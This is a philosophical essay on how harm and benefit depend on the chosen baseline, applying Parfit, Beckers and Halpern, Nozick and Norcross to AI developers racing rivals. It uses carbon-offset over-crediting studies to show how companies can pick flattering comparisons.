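In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) keeps the counterfactual test for single acts but argues that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In his example, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y kills the man painlessly before the poison takes effect. The man would still have died if only one of them had acted differently, but he would have lived if both had, so they harmed him together.

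Parfit defines the group as the smallest set of people who could have spared the victim by all acting differently. In one variation, X has poisoned a man, and Y can save a third person only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man. Y does it only because the man is about to die anyway. If X had not used poison, Y would not have killed, so X alone is responsible for the harm, and Parfit thinks Y acts rightly.

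In the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, Chi's well-being is 40 if our developer builds advanced AI, 30 if the rival does and 45 if neither does. Suppose our developer would have built it even with no rival. Chi then avoids her loss only if neither company builds it, so on Parfit's test they harm her together. If our developer is building only because the rival otherwise would, the rival alone harms her. Whether a developer counts as harming people like Chi therefore depends on what it would do if its competitors stopped. A company with shareholders and a large market for its products will find it hard to prove that it would stop too.

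Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups, writing in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* that "the mistake was mine" (Parfit, 1988). He held that, in the sense that matters morally, an act harms someone only if it is worse for that person. If two men happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment, neither harms him. But if neither knew about the other, both tried to commit murder, and Parfit saw no injustice in punishing both as murderers. If they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because the death was not yet certain at that point.

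In the draft, Parfit places people on a map where higher ground means better outcomes. People in a flat valley can't climb alone, but trying does no harm, so everyone should try if there is any chance that enough others will. On a low peak, anyone who sets off alone goes downhill. A developer with a worse rival is on a low peak, since Chi drops from 40 to 30 if only that developer holds back. Parfit's later view therefore gives the developer no reason to stop unless its rival is likely enough to stop too.

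The drawback of that view is that Chi can lose five points without anybody having harmed her. She would have been worse off if our developer alone had held back. If the rival alone had held back, our developer might still have built its AI, leaving her at 40.

### Harm with a stated default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, consider what an act caused as well as what would have happened without it. If Gus shoots and kills a politician whom Hal would otherwise have killed, their test for causation removes Gus's shot but holds fixed that Hal didn't fire. The politician then lives, so Gus caused his death.

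Their definition of harm also needs a default, a level of well-being to compare the outcome with. An act harms a person if she ends up below the default and the act, rather than some alternative, caused her to have this outcome instead of a better one. It *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the alternative would in fact have left her at least as well off.

One example of the difference between harm and strict harm is a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the danger. If he is right, and alerting him was one of the car's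 options, the car strictly harmed him.

Chi's case has the same structure. Keep fixed the fact that the rival didn't build, take away our developer's AI, and she is at 45. Our developer therefore caused her to have 40 instead of 45. Whether this counts as harm depends on the default:

| Default | Ben, at 52 | Chi, at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival-first world | No harm | No harm |
| Today | No harm | Harm, but not strict harm |
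| World without advanced AI | Harm, but not strict harm | Harm, but not strict harm |

Like Bob, Ben and Chi can argue about which options our developer had. Suppose it could have brought about coordinated building, which would have left Ben at 65 and Chi at 60. Then, with the no-AI default, it strictly harmed them both by going ahead alone.

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the size of a harm from the default or the better outcome, whichever is lower. If Chi's default is her level today, her harm is 45 minus 40, or five points, even though she ends up ten points below that level. This is sensible, because something other than AI caused the other five-point drop.

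The definition handles preemption well, but its results depend heavily on who sets the default. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing one and regard the flexibility as an advantage. They suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, because he depends on tips, but doesn't harm a waiter in a country where nobody expects one. A developer that set its own default could choose the world in which a rival got there first and clear itself of harming anyone.

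*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead. In its version of the assassins example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs before Eve can. The default is that Alice doesn't steal, so she harms him. Beckers and colleagues object that, on this account, a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine follows the default and so does no harm, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Still, it is easier to defend "not building frontier AI" as a company's default action than to defend a particular number as Chi's default well-being.

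### Does the builder benefit Chi?

Preemption can also produce benefits. In another of Parfit's examples, you can save either J's life or K's arm. Someone else will certainly save J if you don't, but only you can save K's arm. In the ordinary sense, saving J's life would benefit him. Parfit thinks you should save K's arm, and that for moral purposes saving J gives him no benefit.

The same rule favors our developer in Chi's case. Chi is at 40 and would have been at 30 if the rival had acted, so by this rule the developer benefited Chi by ten points. But anyone who relies on this comparison should also accept that Gus benefited the politician by killing him before Hal could torture him. Someone who denies that Hal's plans make the murder a benefit has to explain why the rival's plans make Chi's loss one.

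One solution is to treat harm and benefit differently. Beckers and colleagues don't think benefit must always be the mirror image of harm. We could then say that our developer harmed Chi by causing her to have 40 rather than 45, and also spared her a further ten-point loss. Both statements are true, and together they describe her situation better than "benefit" alone.

Good intentions wouldn't change how we describe what our developer did. Parfit imagines a traveller about to cross a desert with a bottle of poisoned water. Someone punctures the bottle, and the traveller dies of thirst instead. If the person who punctured it hoped to save the traveller from the poison, we would say that he was trying to save a life. Parfit argues that the same act from a bad motive should not count as killing. Likewise, Chi is at 40 whether our developer was trying to protect her or to make money, though she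 may have reason to trust a developer more if it was trying to protect her.

### Threats, offers and starting points

If the default needs a justification, it could come from what people have a right to. Robert Nozick took this approach in a 1969 essay on coercion. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave or owning him. When the two comparisons give different results, Nozick uses the course of events that the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

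People can fall below what is normal without anyone having done something wrong. *Coercion*, a 2026 course handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Similarly, a translator who loses clients to cheaper software may have lost nothing she had a right to keep. She would have a much stronger complaint if an AI system killed her, or if a company had trained it on her work without the permission it needed.

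So whether rights put Chi's baseline at 45 depends on why she lost the five points, and people disagree about rights at least as much as about what a rival would have done. *Coercive Wage Offers* mentions critics who think a moral baseline should account for overall well-being as well as rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that Alan Wertheimer, who also defends a moral baseline, thinks different baselines are useful for different questions.

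Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, addresses a related bargaining problem, which is where to start measuring the gains from cooperation so that people can agree on how to share them. James Buchanan proposed starting from what happens when nobody cooperates, which for AI developers would be the race itself. John Harsanyi proposed the threat point, meaning how each party would fare if they all carried out their threats. Gauthier rejects both. He doesn't let anyone start with an advantage gained by making others worse off, because that would let people get better terms by doing more harm.

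Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that Gauthier's rule forbids worsening other people's situation but doesn't require improving it. The rule also makes an exception for someone who can't otherwise avoid worsening their own situation. A developer might appeal to this exception by saying it would go bankrupt if it stopped. But if it would only miss out on future profits, stopping would fail to improve its situation rather than worsen it, so the exception wouldn't apply.

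### The racketeer and the rescuer

Suppose a gang charges a shopkeeper $100 a month and would do $1,000 worth of damage if she refused. If she pays, she is $900 better off than if the gang had carried out its threat. The gang hasn't benefited her, because it is the reason the alternative is so bad. Without the threat, she would have kept her $100.

Removing every wrong from the baseline would go too far, though. Suppose a man pushes a woman into a river and a passer-by pulls her out, breaking her wrist. She had a right not to be in the river, and measured against that baseline, the passer-by made her worse off by breaking her wrist. Yet the passer-by obviously benefited her. The difference is that the passer-by did not commit the wrong in her baseline. A better rule is that no one who wrongs people may take credit for saving them from that wrong.

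Our developer falls between the two. It resembles a gang that charges the shopkeeper $100 a month and keeps out a worse gang that would charge $300. The first gang saves her $200 a month and is not to blame for the second. But if it could keep the second gang out for $20, she can fairly complain about the other $80. Chi has a similar complaint, because the developer could have kept the rival out without leaving her at 40. Ana could easily have made up Chi's loss.

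The comparison with a rescuer is weaker still if our developer helped to make the rival dangerous. Suppose the rival would have moved more slowly if our developer had never entered the race, and would have left Chi at 38 instead of 30. Our developer can then claim that entering spared her two points rather than ten. Showing competitors that a product is profitable doesn't ordinarily wrong anyone, but a company that believes the product could kill everyone has reason to worry about whom it encourages.

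### From a lesser evil to a benefit

Doing harm is sometimes justified as the lesser evil because it prevents something worse, as when firefighters burn a farmer's field to stop a fire from reaching a town. The rival-first comparison can supply part of this justification by showing that our developer prevents more harm than it causes. But burning the field would still be wrong if the firefighters could have stopped the fire with water from a nearby river. Our developer also has to show that it could not have stopped the rival in a less harmful way, such as through an agreement.

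How a frontier developer came to have so few options also matters. The manufacturer of Bob's car can point out that the fence was better than the collision, but it also decided how the car would respond to emergencies. Williams admitted that examples like his leave out how the person got into the situation. George did not found the weapons laboratory and Jim did not bring the soldiers, whereas a frontier developer may have spent years helping to create the race it now has to win.

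Jim's case also differs from our developer's because the villagers are begging him to accept. Chi would presumably choose our developer over the rival if those were her only options, but she would rather that neither built advanced AI, so that choice wouldn't mean she consents to either of them building it.

If our developer meets these conditions, it may be permitted to go ahead. That doesn't oblige George, or an engineer who shares his doubts, to help. Nor does it settle what our developer owes Chi. She has a weaker claim to compensation than a farmer whose field the fire would never have reached, because the rival would have harmed her even more. But firefighters don't profit from burning a field, while our developer and Ana gained a great deal from the act that left Chi five points worse off.

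For everyone to benefit, somebody has to make up those losses and add something more. The eight points from Ana that would satisfy Nozick's proviso only make up the losses. If she gives ten, all three are better off than they would have been without advanced AI, and our developer can say so without mentioning the rival. Payments can make up for lost income, but they can't compensate people whom AI kills, even though the developer may have been justified in exposing everyone to a risk of death to prevent a larger one.

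## How the choice of baseline can turn almost any outcome into a benefit

Compensating everyone who loses is expensive. A developer can avoid that expense and still say that everybody has benefited if it compares the outcome with a worse world. If nobody restricts the choice of baseline, a developer can call almost any outcome a benefit to everyone.

### The formal point

An outcome benefits everyone if each person is better off than in the baseline world. Someone free to choose any baseline can therefore make almost any outcome count as a benefit to everyone by comparing it with a catastrophe big enough to leave every person worse off. The exception is an outcome that leaves someone as badly off as a person could be, because no baseline can make her worse off.

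If the baseline can be extinction, nearly every future that people survive counts as a benefit to everyone. Suppose that being dead counts as zero well-being, and that AI leaves Ana with 6 in 2040, Ben with 4 and Chi with 1. All three have gained compared with a world in which everyone died in 2035. Survivors fail to gain only if their remaining lives are no better than being dead. Several developers say that advanced AI could kill everyone, so they could plausibly propose extinction as the baseline.

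Critics can just as freely choose a baseline that makes almost any outcome a harm. Unless someone is already as well off as a person could be, there is a possible world in which everyone is better off, and compared with that world, AI has harmed everyone.

A claim of benefit is still meaningful, because it can be false once the speaker has fixed the baseline. Our developer leaves Chi at 40, so if the baseline is her level of 50 today, it is false that everyone benefits, regardless of what rivals would have done.

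Even a company that considers only plausible baselines gains from having several to choose from. Suppose an outcome has a 30% chance of counting as a benefit against each of five baselines, independently of the others. The chance that it counts as a benefit against at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a company that checks all five and publishes the most flattering result can usually report a benefit.

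### Norcross's contextualism

In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that claims about harm and benefit always depend on a choice of baseline. He takes the basic facts to be comparisons, since an act can leave someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. On his view, called contextualism, to say that an act harmed her is to say that it left her worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative that is.

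In Norcross's main example, as Eggleston retells it, his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been such a bad son that he deserves nothing. Someone can truly say that the will harmed him if the conversation is about his plans to invest the whole estate, and that it benefited him if the conversation is about how he treated his father. By the same reasoning, a translator discussing the career she expected to have can truly say that AI harmed her, and a developer discussing a reckless rival can truly say that AI benefited the translator.

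Norcross reaches this view by arguing that fixed baselines fail. He imagines a machine that will cause a victim excruciating pain unless somebody presses one of 100 buttons. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, and each lower-numbered button reduces it a little more, down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. A passer-by presses button 99. If the baseline is doing nothing, she has benefited the victim, a conclusion Norcross finds unacceptable.

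Comparing an act with the nearest possible world in which it doesn't happen gives even stranger results. Suppose a violent coach chokes someone, and would have attacked them more savagely if he hadn't. By this test, the choking benefits the victim. The more vicious a person is, the more easily their cruelty counts as a benefit, because they would otherwise have done something worse. Similarly, if a developer would otherwise have released a model with no safeguards, releasing it with feeble ones counts as a benefit to people.

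Eggleston agrees about the coach, but defends two other fixed baselines, one where the person does nothing and one where the person isn't there at all. He accepts that pressing button 99 slightly benefits the victim, and adds that only a monster would choose it. He also finds contextualism odd as an account of what people mean. It implies that someone could say, "I called that act a harm yesterday, and what I said was true, but it wasn't a harm." People can easily tell that the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is, but they don't think of "harm" that way.

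Eggleston then adds 11 more buttons, most of which would make the pain worse than doing nothing. If adding them turns pressing 99 from a harm into a benefit, the result depends too much on which bad options happen to be available. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that the result wouldn't change. In almost any conversation, people would still compare 99 with 0, because 0 is just as easy to press. If he is right, a developer can't turn its work into a benefit by pointing to more reckless rivals if a much better option was equally easy. Developers will answer that the better option would have required international coordination, which is much harder.

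Norcross also shows that Eggleston's two baselines can conflict. Suppose a bystander would have taken over the controls and pressed 0, but left when he saw someone already there. The victim would have suffered the maximum pain if the passer-by had stood still, but none if she had never come. A frontier developer may be in the same position. Perhaps a more careful company would have entered the field but couldn't raise money, because investors thought the existing developer was already the careful one. If the existing developer stops now, a reckless rival wins, but the more careful company might have won if that developer had never existed.

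Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that contextualism says too little about how a conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. Norcross offers no general rule, but replies that people often mean slightly different things by the same word and still communicate, as when one person calls a basketball player tall for a Canadian and another denies that he is tall for a professional. This is a reasonable defence of contextualism as an account of language, but it does little to help someone decide whether a company has kept a pledge.

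But Norcross also writes that what speakers intend to convey is "not entirely up to them", because it depends on what they and their listeners both expect. This limits which baselines a company can leave unstated. A member of the public who reads that AI will benefit everyone presumably doesn't take this to mean that she will be better off than if a rival had killed her, so a company that means only that should say so.

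Norcross thinks the word "harm" doesn't help us decide whether to press the button. Once we know all the options and their results, saying that pressing 99 was a benefit compared with one of them adds nothing.

### Four ways to gain from the choice

The first way is to use the worst plausible rival as the baseline, and a bad enough rival is easier to find as the industry grows. Suppose each rival's AI would leave Chi with a well-being somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and our developer's AI leaves her at 40. With one rival, there is a 40% chance that it would be worse for her. With four rivals, the chance that at least one would be worse is 87%, and with nine it is 99%. Our developer therefore becomes more likely to look beneficial each time somebody founds another AI company, even though its own AI hasn't changed. Weighting each rival by its chance of winning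 would prevent this, since a reckless start-up with no chance of winning would get no weight.

A company can also use one baseline for benefits and another for harms. Suppose its AI discovers a drug that relieves a bookkeeper's arthritis, which raises her welfare by 12 points, but also takes her job, which lowers it by 15. Neither would have happened without AI, and both would have happened if a rival had built the AI instead. The company has therefore left her 3 points worse off than she would be without AI, and no better or worse off than if the rival had built it. But if the company compares the drug with a world without AI and the lost job with a world where the rival built it, it can claim that she gained 12 points, which is not the result under either baseline alone. A critic can swap the two baselines and claim that she lost 15.

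Updating the baseline helps a company most if it updates only when conditions get worse. Suppose fraud costs a country $10 billion a year. Criminals start using AI to imitate people's voices, and the cost rises to $30 billion. A developer then releases a tool that detects fake voices, and the cost falls to $20 billion. The developer can accurately announce that AI has cut fraud by a third since last year, though fraud is twice as high as it was before criminals had AI. If the developer had published a comparison every year, it would also have had to report the year when fraud tripled.

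The remaining way is to make the baseline worse by one's own acts. Bargaining theory shows how well this can work.

Suppose a developer wants to train its models on a newspaper's archive, and a deal would give the two companies 100 points to divide. Without a deal, the developer would have 20 points and the newspaper 40. Economists call this pair of fallbacks the disagreement point. In the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, each side gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 40 points, so the developer ends up with 40 and the newspaper with 60.

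Now suppose, before the talks begin, the developer launches a free news summary service that takes most of the newspaper's readers. The newspaper's fallback drops to zero and the developer's rises to 30.

| | Developer without a deal | Newspaper without a deal | Developer with a deal | Newspaper with a deal | Newspaper's gain from the deal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the summary service | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
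| After the summary service | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 | +35 |

The newspaper ends up with 35 points, which is less than the 40 it could once have had without any deal. By its original fallback, it has lost five points. By its new one, it has gained 35, so the developer appears to have done it more good than in the friendlier negotiation. If D and N are the developer's and the newspaper's fallbacks, then

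newspaper's result = (100 + N − D) / 2

newspaper's gain = (100 − N − D) / 2

Each point the developer takes off the newspaper's fallback therefore lowers the newspaper's result by half a point but raises its measured gain by half a point. By this measure, the developer would benefit the newspaper most by doing as much damage as possible to its fallback before the talks start.

The developer may have launched the summaries without malice, because readers like them. Gauthier's ban on bargaining from an advantage gained by making others worse off might still return the newspaper's starting point to 40. The public can be in a similar position if a developer speeds up the race and then offers protection from whoever else might win it.

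### Evidence from carbon offsets

In the market for carbon offsets, sellers have been estimating what would have happened without them for decades. A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. A forest project can earn credits by preventing deforestation:

credits = emissions expected without the project − emissions that occurred

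This is the formula for benefit again, and nobody can observe its first term. The more trees a seller estimates people would have cut down, the more credits it can sell. Sellers have to use approved methods and submit to outside audits, but the methods have left them a lot of choice.

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 forest projects with "synthetic controls". Each control was a weighted combination of other properties that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. After the projects began, deforestation was consistently lower in the project than in its control in only four cases, and in only one was the difference larger than expected by chance.

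Sellers had usually assumed that past deforestation would continue. But Brazil's policies sharply reduced deforestation between 2004 and 2012, so projects could earn credits for reductions the government had achieved. Only one of the 12 projects had a control area that lost more forest than the seller had predicted. That seller had based its forecast on a model developed with local participation instead of extending the historical trend.

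*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to projects in six other countries, where national deforestation had not fallen as it had in Brazil. Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact* reported the final results. Only eight of 26 projects showed any evidence of reducing deforestation. The 18 projects with enough public data had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers thought only 5.4 million of these, about 6%, would represent real reductions. West and colleagues suggest that sellers may have forecast badly, been stuck with forecasts that the rules fixed for ten years, or inflated the forecasts to make money. The study doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

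Verra, which certified these projects, has objected to press coverage that compared independent estimates with sellers' early predictions, because Verra issues credits for the reductions that projects later report. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the certified figures instead. It combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects and finds that together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence justified. A few very large sellers accounted for most of the excess, and without the nine biggest the ratio was about four.

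The same study's findings are more favorable to the projects than those of the earlier studies. By its estimates, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The certified savings were too high mainly because sellers compared the projects with reference areas that tended to be easier to reach and to have less forest left, and so were under greater threat. In 17 projects with enough data, independent researchers estimated that the typical project saved 0.18% of its forest a year, whereas the certified figure was 0.95%. Some sellers could have used other approved methods that gave more believable results. West (2025), in *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits*, writes that this flexibility left "ample room for manipulation".

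The independent researchers could also have chosen bad comparisons. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* tested whether hidden differences between the forests could explain the gap in 23 projects and concluded that they could not.

Other kinds of offset have similar problems. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received almost a billion credits. They estimate that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions, but the share varied widely:

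| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---:|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | Counted as 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US | Counted as 0% |

Counting these projects' reductions as zero is a little harsh, because the underlying studies found no statistically significant reductions but did not show that there were none.

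Some companies in the waste-gas projects made the baseline worse. Destroying these gases is cheap, and a tonne of them could earn thousands of credits, so a factory could profit by producing more waste and then destroying it. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a Russian plant where waste sulphur hexafluoride had been equal to 2% of the useful gas produced. Once the plant could earn credits, the figure rose to 16.9%. One of the researchers who uncovered this estimated that Russian plants had received between 28 and 33 million extra credits.

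### How far the comparison holds

Like sellers of carbon offsets, AI developers describe what the world would be like without them, and they look better if that world is worse. They have more freedom in what they claim, because no auditor checks what a developer says about its rivals. But a forest project can sell every extra tonne it claims, while a developer profits only indirectly, if investors, recruits or regulators believe it. The developer's incentive to exaggerate may therefore be weaker, and there is no reason to expect it to exaggerate by a factor of 10.7 or any other figure from the carbon market.

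Exaggeration by an AI developer would be much harder to detect. Researchers could check the forest projects by comparing them with other forests, but they can't observe a world economy in which a different company built advanced AI. A forest project also has a limited effect on the rest of the Amazon, though it may push some loggers into neighboring areas, while a frontier developer can change how all its rivals behave.

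Honest mistakes in setting a baseline are probably the problem that applies best to AI. Suppose a developer predicts in 2026 that its rivals will release dangerous models without testing them, and a law then forces every company to test. If the developer keeps its old baseline, it will take credit for what the law achieved, as the Brazilian projects did for their government's policies.

Most of the forest projects in the offset studies seem to have helped, though far less than claimed, so the studies aren't evidence that AI developers do no good. But a claim that everyone benefits is easier to overturn than a claim about the total benefit, because one person's loss disproves it. By the developer's estimate, Chi is ten points better off than she would have been with the reckless rival. If the developer has underestimated by more than ten points how well she would have done with that rival,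 she is worse off.

### What limits on the choice would cost

Naming the baseline in advance would stop a company from choosing the comparison it likes best after seeing the results, but the company could still name a bad baseline. If our developer announces today that it will compare itself with the reckless rival, then Ana, Ben and Chi will all count as gaining in 2040.

An early baseline can also become outdated, as Brazil's did, or give people time to manipulate it. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes research on refrigerant factories, some of which had increased production in the years that would determine their baselines. Other factories received too few credits, which may have cancelled out the effect. It is better to fix the method in advance and calculate the number later. A forest project could choose its comparison forests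 at the start and measure them at the end, and an AI developer could commit to a comparison with what certain competitors go on to do. But West and colleagues point out that sellers of forest credits wouldn't know in advance how many credits a given amount of conservation would earn, and investors dislike that uncertainty.

Using the same baseline for gains and losses would fix the bookkeeper's case, because the developer could no longer claim the 12 points for her drug while ignoring her job. It would make no difference to Ana, Ben and Chi, whose gains and losses are already measured against one baseline at a time. Some people also have good reasons for using two baselines. They might think a company deserves credit only for what its AI caused, but that society should help anyone who falls below today's level, because people plan around what they have. A company could satisfy both concerns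 by reporting every gain and loss against each baseline, though this takes more work and makes the result harder to summarize.

A third rule would exclude worlds the claimant helped to bring about. Suppose again that the rival would have left Chi at 38 rather than 30 if our developer had never entered the race. Chi still gains two points against this corrected baseline. But if the rival would also have left Ben at 53, he is one point worse off with our developer, and the claim to have benefited everyone fails.

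Applying this rule requires a second guess about what would have happened, which is no easier than the first. Taken literally, the rule would also leave a leading developer with hardly any baselines, because it has influenced nearly everything about AI, including the world as it is today. It makes more sense to remove the developer's own contribution from a baseline than to reject the baseline entirely. Even then, repairing damage a company has done doesn't count as a benefit. If a company withdraws a product that criminals were using, people are better off than if it had kept selling the product, and they presumably want companies to have a reason to do this. They can still praise the company for the withdrawal without calling it a benefit.

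Requiring a comparison with the best feasible alternative would be much stricter. Our developer would fail if coordinated building was feasible, since Ben and Chi would both have done better with coordination. But this rule can make it impossible to benefit everyone. Suppose the "best" outcome is the one with the highest total well-being of all feasible outcomes, including the one our developer produces. If everyone did better under our developer than in the best outcome, total well-being under our developer would be higher than the highest feasible total, which is a contradiction.

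The rule also gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Norcross discusses someone who rescues seven people from a burning building when she could have rescued ten at greater risk to herself. If her act is compared with the best alternative, and that is rescuing all ten, she has benefited nobody, because the seven would have been saved in that case too. It is more sensible to say that she benefited seven people and could have saved three more. A developer could likewise report both any benefit it claims and how far its outcome falls short of the best alternative. People would still argue about which alternatives were feasible, and a company that keeps saying coordination is hopeless may make coordination harder.

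An outsider could set the baseline instead, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but may not be enough. For the forest management projects in the United States, California's rules often set the baseline at the average amount of carbon in similar forests nearby, but owners chose which land to enroll. According to Probst and colleagues, that land had already been logged at lower rates for decades, so the owners could earn credits without changing anything. An AI developer might similarly submit its medical tools for assessment and leave out its companion chatbot.

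Under newer rules for forests, independent data providers calculate a baseline for a whole region. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement but not sufficient, because later measurements have differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. An outsider judging AI would also know less than the developers do about their unreleased models, and might have its own interests. A government that sees itself as racing China would be tempted to compare everything with a Chinese victory, while a group campaigning for a ban would prefer a world without advanced AI as the baseline.

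The last proposal is to report several baselines and claim a benefit only if it holds against all of them. This goes further than Circular A-4, which merely tells agencies to consider reporting more than one. Our developer fails, because Chi is worse off than she is today and than she would be without AI. But it could pass with compensation. To gain against every baseline, each person has to end up above the highest level that any of the baselines gives her:

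| | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest of the rival-first, present-day and no-AI baselines | 60 | 55 | 50 | 165 |
| Our developer, without compensation | 90 | 52 | 40 | 182 |
| Our developer, if Ana gives up 15 points | 75 | 56 | 51 | 182 |
| Highest if coordination is also a baseline | 80 | 65 | 60 | 205 |

If Ana gives four points to Ben and 11 to Chi, all three are better off than in any of the three usual baselines. This is possible only because our developer's total of 182 is more than 165, the sum of each person's highest level across the baselines. That sum is higher than 160, the largest total in any one baseline, because each person's highest level can come from a different baseline.

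This rule will reject some true claims. If an outcome has a 70% chance of passing each of five baselines, independently of the others, it will pass all five only about 17% of the time. An error in a single forecast could also make a true claim fail.

Somebody also has to decide which baselines are on the list. If anyone may add one, a critic can add a world without disease or war, and no outcome will ever pass. If the developer writes the list, it can leave out coordination, and then Ana's 15 points are enough to pass. With coordination on the list, no way of sharing the 182 points would pass, because everyone would have to end up above levels that total 205.
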